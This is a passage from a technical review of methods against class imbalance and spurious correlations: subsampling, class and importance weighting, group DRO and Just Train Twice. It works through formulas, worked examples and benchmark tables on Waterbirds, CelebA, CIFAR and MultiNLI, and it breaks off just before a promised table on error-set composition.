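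Whether subsampling helps depends on the tails of the distribution. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that it beats ERM for distributions such as the Gaussian but has no reliable advantage for bounded ones such as the uniform. If each class were spread evenly from −1 to +1 around its centre, the most extreme of 100 examples would come within about 0.02 of the end, and another 9,900 examples would move the boundary by only 0.01. They describe distributions such as the Gaussian as heavy-tailed, though statisticians usually class Gaussian tails as light. Their theorems don't cover distributions that are heavy-tailed in the usual sense, such as the Pareto.

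With groups, the direction of the boundary changes as well. Suppose the waterbirds form two round clouds of points, a large one for water backgrounds and a small one for land. If the large cloud's radius exceeds the small one's by more than the distance between their centres, the small cloud lies entirely inside the large one. None of its points can then be the closest to the boundary, so the classifier is the same as it would be without the minority group. In the theorem, this condition makes ERM converge to a classifier that uses the spurious feature. Subsampling shrinks the large cloud until some minority points lie outside it.

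Gaussian clouds of 1,057 and 56 points, the numbers of waterbirds on water and on land, have radii that differ by about one standard deviation. For the theory to apply, the two backgrounds would therefore have to be very close together, which makes the background a weak feature. The theory also requires a core feature that separates the training data on its own. Sagawa and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, a strong spurious feature and a noisy core feature, so the two theories describe different ways for ERM to fail.

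The geometric theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. In the example with one feature, subsampling cuts the minority's error from about 0.04% to 0.003%. Both errors are tiny because classes barely overlap if a straight boundary can separate them in a large sample. Errors on real benchmarks are much larger. When Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on group-balanced subsets, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they first reduced the features to four dimensions, where a linear model has little capacity to memorise. But they compared subsampling only with ERM, so the experiment shows that balancing helps, but not that discarding data works better than weighting it.

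Their theory also assumes that all groups have the same shape. LaBonte and colleagues measured how much each group's features vary in the direction of greatest variation. On the four standard benchmarks, the minority group within a class almost always varied more than the majority group, which makes it harder for the majority's features to enclose the minority's.

### Shifting the boundary instead

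When only the classes are imbalanced, the boundary can be corrected without discarding data. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) studied maximum-margin classifiers for two Gaussian classes in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, with a number of features comparable to the number of examples. Fitting the training data pushes every example that would have fallen on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, out to the edge of the margin. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a minority share of 15%, this happened to more than half of the minority class. Fitting does not move new minority examples in this way, so many of them fall on the wrong side.

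The remedy is to require a larger margin for the minority class. If the minority's margin is $\tau$ times the majority's, the boundary keeps its direction and only the constant term $\beta_0$ changes:

$$\beta_0(\tau)=\beta_0(1)+\frac{\tau-1}{\tau+1}\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the margin of the ordinary classifier. With the best $\tau$, the two classes have equal error rates in the limit of large samples. That value is very roughly one over the square root of the minority share, or 2.6 for a share of 15%.

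Lyu and colleagues also state that undersampling is typically ineffective on separable data. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not test it, and the claim conflicts with the theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues.

When the boundary's direction is wrong, shifting it cannot fix the same problem across groups. In Waterbirds, moving the boundary to classify more waterbirds on land correctly would misclassify more landbirds on water. In CelebA, blond men are the only small group, so moving the boundary towards "not blond" can help them without harming another minority.

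### When the discarded examples are worth keeping

Majority examples are useful only if they provide information about the minority. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) studied algorithms that can assume little about the form of the data. They proved that if only the class proportions change between training and testing, some undersampling algorithm is always minimax optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does better in the worst case. The same holds for groups whose distributions overlap little. An algorithm can do better than undersampling if the overlap is large or if it uses further knowledge about how the training and test data differ.

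Stromberg and colleagues assume much more. Their two classes are Gaussian distributions of the same shape on opposite sides of a midpoint, so every majority example helps locate the minority. They also assume fewer features than examples, so the classifier usually can't fit all the data. Under these assumptions, class weights do better than subsampling.

Their results for squared loss give both methods an error of the same form. Let $s$ be the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint, in standard deviations, and let $Q$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a given value. Then

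$$\text{error}=Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-r}}{\sqrt{r+s^2}}\right),\qquad r_{\text{weights}}=\frac{\delta}{4\pi_+\pi_-},\qquad r_{\text{subsampling}}=\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of features per training example and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the minority and majority shares. For weights, $r$ is the number of features divided by the effective sample size under ordinary class balancing. For subsampling, it is the number of features divided by the number of examples kept. With a minority share of 20%, the weighted data are worth 64% of the full sample and the subsample 40%. The table uses that share and $s=2$.

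| Features per example | Error with best weights | Error with subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.4% | 17.9% |

The difference is negligible when examples are plentiful and grows as they become scarce. At 0.4 features per example in the full dataset, the subsample has as many features as examples, and the model trained on it reaches 50% error. Least squares without a penalty is known to perform badly when the two counts are equal, so even a modest penalty would probably narrow the gap.

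These error rates come from theory and simulation. The tests on photographs in the main part of the paper compare different weights with one another rather than with subsampling. The networks in those tests also used few of their features. For CelebA hair texture, three dimensions captured 99% of the variation. If only those three matter, the ratio of dimensions to images is 0.003 when retraining on 1,000 images, and reweighting and subsampling should be almost equal.

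### Class balancing over many epochs

LaBonte and colleagues compared the class-balancing methods while fine-tuning all layers of pretrained networks. They used a ConvNeXt-V2 image network for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for the coarse version of CivilComments. They trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other two datasets, without early stopping.

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training with upsampling and upweighting, and ended up no better than without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class. If each epoch has as many draws as there are images in the dataset, 20 epochs of upsampling on CelebA use each photograph of a blond person about 67 times and each of the others about 12 times. Well-chosen early stopping appeared to prevent most of the decline. That may explain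 why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned their settings with group labels, got good results from upsampling on the same data.

Subsampling by class avoided the collapse on CelebA and was the best method there, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. It failed on Waterbirds, where it discarded most of the landbirds on water.

LaBonte and colleagues tested their mixture of partial subsampling and upsampling. On CivilComments, cutting the larger class to three times the size of the smaller one before upsampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, higher than all three standard methods. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 gave 81.1%, against 79.9% for upsampling. This ratio keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as full subsampling. With three runs and 642 test images in each group of waterbirds, the 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse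 but did not match subsampling.

The ratios were originally chosen using group labels on the validation data, which someone balancing only by class may not have. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, gave the same method and ratio as the original selection on each of the three datasets.

The experiments also limit the earlier finding about model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned image networks with 3 to 88 million parameters and BERT models with 4 to 109 million. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it. Sagawa and colleagues used smaller networks and balanced by group rather than by class, so comparing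 the two studies does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

### What decides the comparison

| Study and data | Trained part | Balanced by | Fits the training data | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Whole network | Group | Yes | Subsampling |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Linear classifier on fixed features | Group | Yes | Subsampling |
| LaBonte and colleagues, CelebA | Whole network | Class | Nearly or fully | Subsampling |
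| LaBonte and colleagues, Waterbirds | Whole network | Class | Nearly or fully | Upsampling or mixture |
| LaBonte and colleagues, CivilComments | Whole network | Class | Nearly or fully | Mixture |
| Stromberg and colleagues, Gaussian data | Linear classifier on fixed features | Class | No | Weights |

Whether reweighting is the better choice depends on whether the trained part of the model can fit all the data, not simply on whether the features are fixed. Sagawa and colleagues used fixed features for Waterbirds, but their 10,000 random projections outnumbered the 4,795 images, so the classifier could fit every image and upweighting did badly. Stromberg and colleagues, by contrast, had fewer features than examples. A retrained last layer may or may not be able to fit all the data.

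Strong regularization or early stopping can keep the example weights effective even in a large model, and reweighting then learns from more data than subsampling does. But reweighting needs careful tuning, usually with group labels for the validation data. Subsampling is less sensitive to these settings, so it is the safer choice for someone who cannot tune them well.

Balancing by class instead of by group can reverse the result. Only group balancing removes the correlation between label and attribute, so the failure of class subsampling on Waterbirds is not evidence against group subsampling.

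The smaller the smallest group, the more data subsampling discards. On Waterbirds, subsampling by group leaves only 224 images, and a linear layer with 512 features could probably fit all of them without error. The result may also depend on which majority examples are kept in such a small subsample. Training a linear classifier on each of several subsets and averaging the classifiers uses more of the majority data without repeating minority examples more often within any one subset. LaBonte and colleagues point out that this works for linear models but not for whole networks, whose weights cannot simply be averaged.

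## Estimating importance weights for deep networks

Group and class weights come from counting examples, which works only if someone knows which groups or classes differ between training and testing. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) considered the case where the right weights are unknown but a small labelled sample from the test distribution is available. This sample, which they use as a validation set, is too small to train a good network. In one experiment, training on 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images gave a test accuracy of only 45.6%. Their method instead uses the sample to estimate an importance weight for every example in a much larger training set.

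### The circular dependency

The classical approach estimates the weights first and then trains a classifier with them. According to Fang and colleagues, this works very well for simple data but not for complex data such as images. The weight depends on both the input and the label, so estimating it is not necessarily easier than classification. So if the classifier has to be a deep network, the weight estimator needs similar power. But some estimators have no model that could be made deeper, and others have constraints that do not suit training in small batches.

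One way around this is to compare examples by a trained classifier's features instead of by their pixels. But this is circular, because estimating good weights then requires features from a good classifier, which itself needs good weights to train.

To see what the features need, write $z=\pi(x,y)$ for the transformed example. Fang and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{p_{\text{te}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x,y)}=\frac{p_{\text{te}}(z)}{p_{\text{tr}}(z)}$$

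if $\pi$ is fixed, deterministic and invertible, which means that no two different examples share the same $z$. Real features meet the last condition only approximately. A Waterbirds network that ignored the background completely would give waterbirds on land the same features as waterbirds on water, so no estimator working from those features could give the two groups different weights. A network that relies on the background would keep this information.

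### Kernel mean matching

To estimate the weights, Fang and colleagues use kernel mean matching, a method from 2007. A kernel $k(z,z')$ measures the similarity of two examples. It equals 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each kernel corresponds to a feature map $\phi$, and the method chooses weights that bring the weighted average of the $n_{\text{tr}}$ training examples close to the plain average of the $n_{\text{v}}$ validation examples:

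$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\frac{1}{n_{\text{tr}}}\sum_{i}w_i\,\phi(z_i^{\text{tr}})-\frac{1}{n_{\text{v}}}\sum_{j}\phi(z_j^{\text{v}})\Big\|^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives an equivalent problem that needs only the similarities:

$$\min_w\ w^\top Kw-2\,\kappa^\top w,\qquad K_{ij}=k(z_i^{\text{tr}},z_j^{\text{tr}}),\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{n_{\text{tr}}}{n_{\text{v}}}\sum_j k(z_i^{\text{tr}},z_j^{\text{v}})$$

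$$\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_i\le B,\qquad \Big|\frac{1}{n_{\text{tr}}}\sum_i w_i-1\Big|\le\epsilon$$

The term with $\kappa$ raises the weights of training examples that resemble many validation examples. The term with $K$ penalizes large weights on training examples that resemble one another. The cap $B$, which ranged from 10 to 100 in the experiments, stops a few examples from dominating. True importance weights average 1 over the training distribution, so the last constraint keeps the estimated average within $\epsilon$ of 1.

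Suppose a batch has five training images, three with correct labels and two with wrong ones, while every validation label is correct. Let $z$ be the network's loss on the image, low for correct labels and high for wrong ones, and let the kernel be 1 between images of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If the weights of the correctly labelled images add up to $S$ and those of the others to $T$, the objective is $S^2+T^2-10S$, which is smallest at $S=5$ and $T=0$. Dividing $S$ equally gives each correctly labelled image a weight of $5/3 \approx 1.67$, and each mislabelled image gets 0. These are the true importance weights, because correct labels make up 60% of this training data and 100% of the test data, a ratio of $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$.

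### Static and dynamic weighting

Static importance weighting goes through the circle once:

1. Train a network on the training data without weights.
2. Use it to transform the training and validation examples.
3. Estimate the weights by kernel mean matching.
4. Train a second network with these weights.

The first network learns from the wrong distribution, so its features are biased towards the training data. Dynamic importance weighting updates the network and the weights in turn, in every batch:

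1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples.
2. Transform both with the current network.
3. Estimate weights for the training batch while holding the network fixed.
4. Multiply the training losses by the weights and update the network while holding the weights fixed.

The transformation can use either the output of a hidden layer or the loss. Hidden-layer outputs do not contain the label, so Fang and colleagues match each class separately and multiply the result by the ratio of the class's test share to its training share. This leaves few examples for each match. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so a batch has too few images per class for the method to work.

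The loss-value version replaces each example by a single number, $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$, which already takes the label into account. It aims for weights that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{tr}}}\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i^{\text{tr}}),y_i^{\text{tr}}\big)\approx\frac{1}{n_{\text{v}}}\sum_j\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j^{\text{v}}),y_j^{\text{v}}\big)$$

for the current parameters $\theta$. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the true ratios, and many sets of weights can meet it. The weights only have to suit the current network, because the next batch brings new ones.

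On Waterbirds, the loss-value version would need to raise the weights of high-loss examples instead of lowering them. A network that relies on the background has high losses on waterbirds on land, and a group-balanced validation set would contain many such photographs. But once the network had memorised the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, their losses would be close to zero and no longer distinguish them from the majority.

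### Results with wrong labels

Most experiments in the 2020 paper used label noise. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues changed each training label with 40% probability to one of the other nine classes, chosen at random. They kept 1,000 images with correct labels for validation. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels wrong | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on the 1,000 clean images only | 45.6% |
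| No weights | 69.6% |
| Kernel mean matching on raw images | 44.3% |
| Static weighting, hidden-layer features | 65.6% |
| Static weighting, loss values | 76.4% |
| Learning to reweight | 76.7% |
| Dynamic weighting, loss values | 80.4% |

Learning to reweight, an earlier method, adjusts the weights to lower the validation loss directly. Badly estimated weights can hurt performance. Kernel mean matching on raw images was 25 points worse than using no weights, and slightly worse than discarding the noisy data.

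The dynamic method beat plain kernel mean matching by 36 points, but the static version with loss values beat it by 32. Fang and colleagues describe the static approach as only slightly better than having no feature extractor, which fits some of their hidden-layer results but not those with loss values. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, static weighting with loss values reached 88.7% at the same noise level, and the dynamic method reached 88.3%. The dynamic method had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, at 53.7% against 47.4%.

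Even random weights can help with noisy labels. On Fashion-MNIST with 40% noise, training with random weights gave 84.6% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for no weights and 80.5% for kernel mean matching on raw images. Some of the benefit of weighting in these experiments may therefore come from disturbing the training process, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise.

These gains are consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theorem on the fading effect of weights, which assumes that every weight converges to a positive value. The dynamic method gave mislabelled images weights close to zero, which nearly discards them. Group weights are positive for every example, so success with label noise does not imply success with spurious correlations.

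### Results with the true weights

For class imbalance, Fang and colleagues could compare the estimated weights with the true ones. They kept 4,000 training images in each of eight Fashion-MNIST classes and reduced the other two, bags and ankle boots, by a factor of 100 or 200. The test set was balanced, and the validation set had ten images per class. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets.

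| Fashion-MNIST | Imbalance 100 | Imbalance 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5% (1.3) | 79.1% (1.2) |
| Kernel mean matching on raw images | 83.5% (1.1) | 80.3% (2.2) |
| Dynamic weighting | 84.0% (1.8) | 81.4% (1.0) |
| True weights | 83.3% (1.1) | 80.2% (2.1) |

At an imbalance of 100, the differences are well within the variation between runs. At 200, dynamic weighting has a fairly clear lead over no weights, but not over the true weights. Correct weights alone helped little or not at all, so an estimator that recovered them perfectly would not have done much better than ordinary training.

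The dynamic method's learned weights were not especially accurate either. At an imbalance of 100, the true weights are 0.8 for the common classes and 80 for the rare ones. Fang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.45 for the dynamic method and 1.10 for kernel mean matching on raw images. If these figures are averages over all training images, giving every image a weight of 1 would produce a lower error, about 0.40. The dynamic method does better on root mean square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, with 3.2 against about 4.0 for equal weights.

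Fading is one possible reason why the true weights did not help. Another is that weighting may have had no effect on many batches. With 256 images per batch and an imbalance of 100, about 53% of ordinary random batches contain no bag or ankle boot. Because Fang and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1 within each batch, weighted and unweighted training are identical on those batches.

The accuracies are averages over all ten classes, so a 10-point gain on both bags and ankle boots would raise them by only 2 points. The paper does not report worst-group accuracy or include experiments with a spurious attribute.

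The study also did not test group DRO or any other distributionally robust method, so it provides no direct evidence that simple reweighting matches robust training. Fang and colleagues argue that these methods are sensitive to outliers and wrong labels because they focus on the worst case. They also argue that plain weighting fails on complex data and needs a more elaborate replacement.

The 2025 replication *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* found similar results for class imbalance. It used known class ratios, so it did not test estimation. Weighting did not improve a network that told cats from dogs when there were 4 to 16 images of one animal for every image of the other, and adding an L2 penalty did not help. However, weights did correct a small network's bias on a simple two-dimensional dataset with a 10 to 1 imbalance, even after 10,000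 epochs. The replication also varied the mix of cats and dogs within a broader "animal" class. Test accuracy there was about 50% with or without weights, no better than guessing between two classes, so this experiment provides little evidence about weighting.

### Test examples of a kind missing from training

In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved that when the training data lack some kinds of test example, the weighted training loss underestimates the test loss for every classifier because it leaves out those examples.

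They illustrate the consequence with four squares in a two-by-two grid. The training data cover only the two squares on the left, with one class above the other. If the squares on the right have the same arrangement, a classifier can extend its horizontal boundary. If the arrangement on the right is reversed, the same boundary misclassifies every point there, so test accuracy is 50%, however good the weights are.

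Their remedy, generalised importance weighting, divides the validation data into examples that resemble the training data and examples that do not. If $\alpha$ is the share of test examples covered by the training data, the loss to minimise is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}\big[w_{\text{in}}\,\ell\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell\big]$$

Here $w_{\text{in}}$ is the importance weight for the covered part of the test distribution, and the second average is over the uncovered part. Fang and colleagues divide the validation data by briefly training a network on the training set and fitting a one-class support vector machine to its features to detect outliers. They then use dynamic weighting for the covered part and add the uncovered validation examples directly to the training data.

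In one test, all the training digits were red, while the test digits were red, green or blue in equal numbers. Dynamic weighting reached 39.5% accuracy, about what a network would get by recognising every red digit and guessing the rest. Generalised weighting reached 93.9%. A much simpler baseline, which trained on the red digits and then continued on the validation images alone, reached 80.4%.

This experiment comes close to balancing by group. The red test digits look like the red training digits, so no red digit needs more weight than another. The formula gives a third of the total weight to the red training images and two thirds to the few green and blue validation images. In effect, the method upweights by colour, using an outlier detector instead of colour labels. Fang and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary training on both sets with the validation images upweighted, so we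 can't tell how much the dynamic weights add.

The advantage was smaller on a task with 20 broad categories of photographs, in which the training set contained two of the five subclasses in each category. Generalised weighting scored 59.7%, ahead of dynamic weighting at 55.8% but behind a method that aligns the features of each class across the two datasets, at 60.9%. When the researchers added label noise or class imbalance, generalised weighting beat all the baselines. They caution that the method needs enough validation data drawn exactly from the test distribution. Training on the validation examples can also make the validation results too optimistic.

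### Faster weight estimation

The 2020 method solves a full matching problem for every batch, even though the next update changes the features and makes the solution outdated. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a single gradient step. The algorithm stores a weight for every training example, takes one step from the stored values and moves the result back within the constraints. On ImageNet, this reduced training time per epoch by more than 95%.

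The speed made it possible to test weighting on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, again with 40% of the labels wrong. Accuracy was 57.7% without weights, 64.7% with accelerated kernel mean matching, and 65.9% with a variant that measures the mismatch between distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence. These runs used 20,000 correctly labelled images for validation.

That variant can also work with very little validation data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, reducing the validation set from 1,000 images to 10 lowered its accuracy from 87.1% to 86.1%, while the 2020 method's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 61.0%. Fang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training converges to a stationary point of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. The theorem does not establish that the weights converge to the true ratios.

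*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the dynamic approach to training a classifier from two unlabelled datasets. A neural network predicts the weights from the label and the features that the classifier uses. The weights stay fixed during each classifier update, because training could otherwise lower the weighted loss by setting every weight to zero.

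The evidence on imbalance is still limited. The experiments with accelerated weighting covered only label noise and class imbalance, not groups defined by a spurious attribute. For class imbalance, Fang and colleagues made half of the Fashion-MNIST classes rare. At an imbalance of 100, the 2020 method scored 74.2% and the accelerated versions scored between 73.1% and 74.3%. The only other baseline reported for this experiment, training on the validation set alone, scored 65.6%. The comparison shows that the new method is faster, but not whether estimating the weights was worthwhile, because it doesn't include unweighted training or the true weights.

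## Group DRO and methods that infer the groups

Importance weights prepare a classifier for one particular test distribution, so someone has to know that distribution or have a sample from it. Group DRO needs only the groups themselves. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues train for the worst possible mixture of the groups, which is always a single group, so the objective is to minimise the highest group loss:

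$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Training requires a group label for every training example, but the trained classifier doesn't need one to classify a new image.

### The algorithm

The most direct approach would be to find the group with the highest loss at each step and train on that group alone. An earlier algorithm chose the worst group in this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a share $q_g$ of the total weight and changes the shares gradually. Writing $L_g$ for the current loss of group $g$, each round has three steps:

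1. Multiply each group's share by $e^{\eta_q L_g}$, so that groups with high losses gain the most.
2. Divide all the shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Take a gradient step on the model, with each group's loss multiplied by its share.

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q L_h}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\,\nabla L_g(\theta)$$

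The practical version estimates the losses from small batches. For the same number of epochs, it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

The table shows two rounds with invented losses and a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.5.

| Group | Share at start | Loss | Share after round 1 | New loss | Share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 25% | 0.1 | 17.3% | 0.2 | 13.6% |
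| Landbirds on water | 25% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 26.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25% | 1.6 | 36.7% | 1.0 | 42.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 25% | 0.4 | 20.1% | 0.4 | 17.5% |

In the first round, the factor is $e^{0.8}=2.23$ for waterbirds on land and $e^{0.05}=1.05$ for landbirds on land. The four factors add up to 6.07, so waterbirds on land get 2.23/6.07, or 36.7%, of the weight. The gradient step then lowers their loss from 1.6 to 1.0, which is still the highest of the four, so their share rises again.

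The shares depend on all the losses so far. Over the two rounds, the losses add up to 2.6 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, so the ratio of their shares is $e^{0.5\times2.3}=3.2$. If one group's loss stayed above another's indefinitely, the ratio of their shares would grow without limit. The shares can therefore settle only when all groups that keep some weight have equal losses. With $\eta_q=0$, the shares would stay at 25% and the method would reduce to group balancing.

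For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover neural networks.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Like fixed weights, group DRO has little further effect once a network fits every training example and the loss is close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

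| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
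| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, the two methods had the same worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and nearly the same on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 17 points higher, even though both networks fitted all the training data. The paper's summary does not mention this exception.

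The strong penalty was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA. The networks could no longer fit all the training data, so they fit some groups at the expense of others. ERM lost accuracy on the smallest groups because they contribute little to the average loss, and its worst-group accuracy was lower than with standard regularisation. Group DRO kept the worst group's training accuracy high, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

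ERM is a weak comparison under these settings. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method's penalty and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 6.7% in the table. Group DRO reached 91.4%, so its lead shrank from 79 points to 28.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model trained by group DRO, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this generalisation gap to each group's training loss:

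$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter. On Waterbirds, the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. The two groups' adjusted losses are therefore equal when the training loss on waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower than on landbirds on land. At $C=4$, the adjustment was too strong and reduced accuracy on the large groups.

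Together with the strong L2 penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The adjustment would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to an average does not change which parameters minimise it.

### When fixed weights give the same solution

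Group DRO can be thought of as a search for the right group weights, which raises the question of whether training with those weights from the start would work as well. Sagawa and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist if the loss is convex and the set of allowed parameters and the set of possible test distributions are both convex and compact. Under these conditions, the group DRO solution is one of the minimisers of the expected loss for at least one of those test distributions.

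These weights need not be the balanced ones. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the losses of its two groups are

$$L_A(\theta)=\theta^2,\qquad L_B(\theta)=4(\theta-1)^2$$

The larger loss is smallest at $\theta=2/3$, where both losses equal 0.44. Equal weights give $\theta=0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. To reach $\theta=2/3$, group A needs a weight of 2/3 and group B a weight of 1/3, because B's loss is twice as steep as A's at that point. The calculation doesn't use the group sizes. The right weights depend on the slopes of the losses at the solution, so finding them takes as much work as solving the group DRO problem.

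For non-convex losses, there may be no group weights for which minimizing the weighted loss gives the group DRO solution. In a counterexample by Sagawa and colleagues, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. A simple version has three possible models, with losses of (0.6, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0) on two groups. Group DRO picks the first model, which has a weighted loss of 0.6 whatever the weights. One of the other two always has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss never picks the first model. Under certain conditions, some weighting makes the gradient zero at the group DRO solution, but that point need not be a minimum of the weighted loss.

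In theory, group DRO can find solutions for neural networks that fixed weights cannot. Whether this happens on real datasets has to be tested empirically. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with what they call upweighting, which they implemented as upsampling by group. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with standard errors, calculated from the size of the test group, in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Upsampling by group | Group DRO |
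|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, upsampling achieved nearly all of group DRO's improvement over ERM. If the two methods' errors were independent, group DRO's lead over upsampling would be about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the constant $C$, although the researchers limited their search over its values.

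Group DRO had a clear advantage on only one of the three datasets, MultiNLI. Upsampling did worse than ERM there, apparently because training overemphasised the rare group and fit the others less well. When some groups are easier to fit than others, equal weights can leave the group losses very unequal, and group DRO responds to those differences.

### Just Train Twice

Both upsampling by group and group DRO require group labels for the whole training set. A method by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, uses the errors of an ordinary network as a substitute:

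1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect all the training examples that this network misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that repeats each example in the error set $\lambda$ times and includes every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new training set by ERM.

The method assumes that a network early in training has learned the spurious correlation but has not yet memorised the exceptions, so its errors fall mainly on minority examples. The choice of $T$ matters because a network that trains for too long also fits the minority examples, and the error set shrinks or disappears. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and dropped with shorter or longer training.

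The table gives the original worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

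Liu and colleagues report that their method closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. They note that simply balancing the labels also matches group DRO on CivilComments, so the result there is weak evidence that finding minority groups caused the improvement. Average accuracy fell on every dataset, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

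### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to examine the error sets afterwards. On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land (87.5%). They also report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data, which lets us calculate the set's composition. The last column shows how a repetition factor of 50, chosen here for illustration, would change the training data.

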